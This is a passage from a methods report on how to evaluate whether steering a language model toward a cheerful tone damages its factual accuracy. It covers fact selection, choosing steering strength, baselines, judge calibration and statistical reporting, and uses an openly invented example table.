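**1. The evaluator selects facts the model already knows.** They ask the unsteered model several hundred open questions, sample eight replies to each, and keep the questions with at least seven correct replies. Testing only known facts is common in studies, but the threshold of seven out of eight is a suggestion. Eight replies are enough to separate known facts from unknown ones, though ruling out a rare wrong answer takes hundreds of samples.

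Selection also lets through some facts that the model got right by luck. A fact that the model gets right only 70% of the time has a 26% chance of passing, and the model's accuracy on it would then seem to fall in the next test even without steering. The evaluator should therefore draw new replies from the unsteered model and use those as the baseline. Some questions should also come with an irrelevant passage, because Goyal and Daumé found most of the damage on questions of that kind.

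**2. The evaluator chooses the strength on separate facts.** They set aside about a third of the facts, try several strengths on them and keep the one with the highest joint success. Wu and colleagues, Goyal and Daumé, and Ding and colleagues all use separate data to choose the strength, but choosing it by joint success is this report's suggestion.

Choosing the strength that scores best on the test questions would inflate the result. Suppose 20 strengths all have a true success rate of 60%, and the evaluator tests each on 100 replies. If the sampling errors were independent, the best strength would score about 69% on average by luck alone. The evaluator can still publish results for the other strengths, as long as the main result uses the strength chosen in advance.

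**3. Prompt and random-vector baselines.** One baseline uses a prompt to request a cheerful tone. A developer choosing between prompting and steering needs this comparison, though Jørgensen and Hansen note that it can seem unfair to steering because developers train chat models to follow instructions.

The other baseline steers with a random vector of the same length. If the model loses as many facts with this vector as with the cheerful one, the damage probably comes from the size of the push rather than its direction. *SAEScientist-Bench* (2026) includes this control. Its judge sees an unsteered reply, a steered one and a randomly steered one, unlabelled and in shuffled order. It scores each from 0 to 4 for the target concept and for how well it still does the task. Several random vectors would be safer than one, since a single vector could happen to be unusually harmful or harmless.

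**4. Separate judges score fact and style.** One judge marks the fact as correct, wrong or missing, so that replies without a usable answer don't count as lost facts. Another judge marks the tone of the same reply and ignores whether it is true. The style judge needs written criteria, like those of Sprejer and colleagues, who gave each style its own weighted list. Wu and colleagues use a separate prompt for each of their three marks, after finding that a single combined prompt didn't work. If judging every reply costs too much, top-k overlap can help find replies that changed, but the evaluator should also judge a random sample of the rest.

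People should then mark some replies from every condition, because a judge may find facts harder to recognise in an unusual style. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) uses human marks to estimate two properties of a judge. Sensitivity is the share of correct replies that it passes, and specificity is the share of incorrect replies that it fails. The standard correction is

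true rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose steering makes a model's replies cheerful, but 80% are correct both before and after. The judge's specificity is always 95%, but its sensitivity is 98% for the plain replies and 85% for the cheerful ones. It would pass 79.4% of the plain replies and 69% of the cheerful ones, so steering would appear to lower accuracy by about ten points even though accuracy had not changed. With the right sensitivity for each condition, the formula gives 80% both times. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns against using one set of human marks to correct scores for different models without justification. Steering can change a model's replies enough for the same warning to apply.

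**5. Report joint success with intervals.** The results for 200 known facts, with one new reply to each, might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Condition | Fact correct | Cheerful | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | 97% | 8% | 8% |
| Prompt asking for cheerfulness | 95% | 60% | 58% |
| Steering | 80% | 80% | 62% |
| Random vector | 90% | 9% | 8% |

Steering has the highest joint success, but it lowers accuracy by 17 points, compared with two for prompting and seven for the random vector. The random vector's result suggests that a push of that size may do some of the damage in any direction. The joint score doesn't measure whether the extra cheerfulness is worth the lost facts. A company answering medical questions would probably choose prompting, so a report should always give the separate scores too.

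The lead in joint success is also uncertain. The 95% intervals are about 55% to 68% for steering and 51% to 65% for prompting. Because both conditions use the same questions, the evaluator can apply McNemar's test to the joint results. If 30 questions pass only under steering and 22 only under prompting, a gap at least that large in either direction would occur by chance about a third of the time. The intervals should also include the uncertainty added by correcting for the judge's errors. With several replies per question, the evaluator should calculate the intervals by resampling whole questions, because replies to the same question tend to succeed or fail together.

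The protocol needs some changes for edits, and researchers have yet to test them. The evaluator would score each edit rather than each reply, checking that the model uses the new fact coherently across several wordings and still gives its original answers about neighbouring subjects. The baselines could be the unedited model with the new fact in its prompt, and a model with an edit to an unrelated subject. Requiring every neighbouring fact to survive would be too strict, because if each of ten had an independent 95% chance of surviving, all ten would survive only about 60% of the time. A fairer rule would set the number of permitted losses in advance, based on how often the unedited model changes its own answers.
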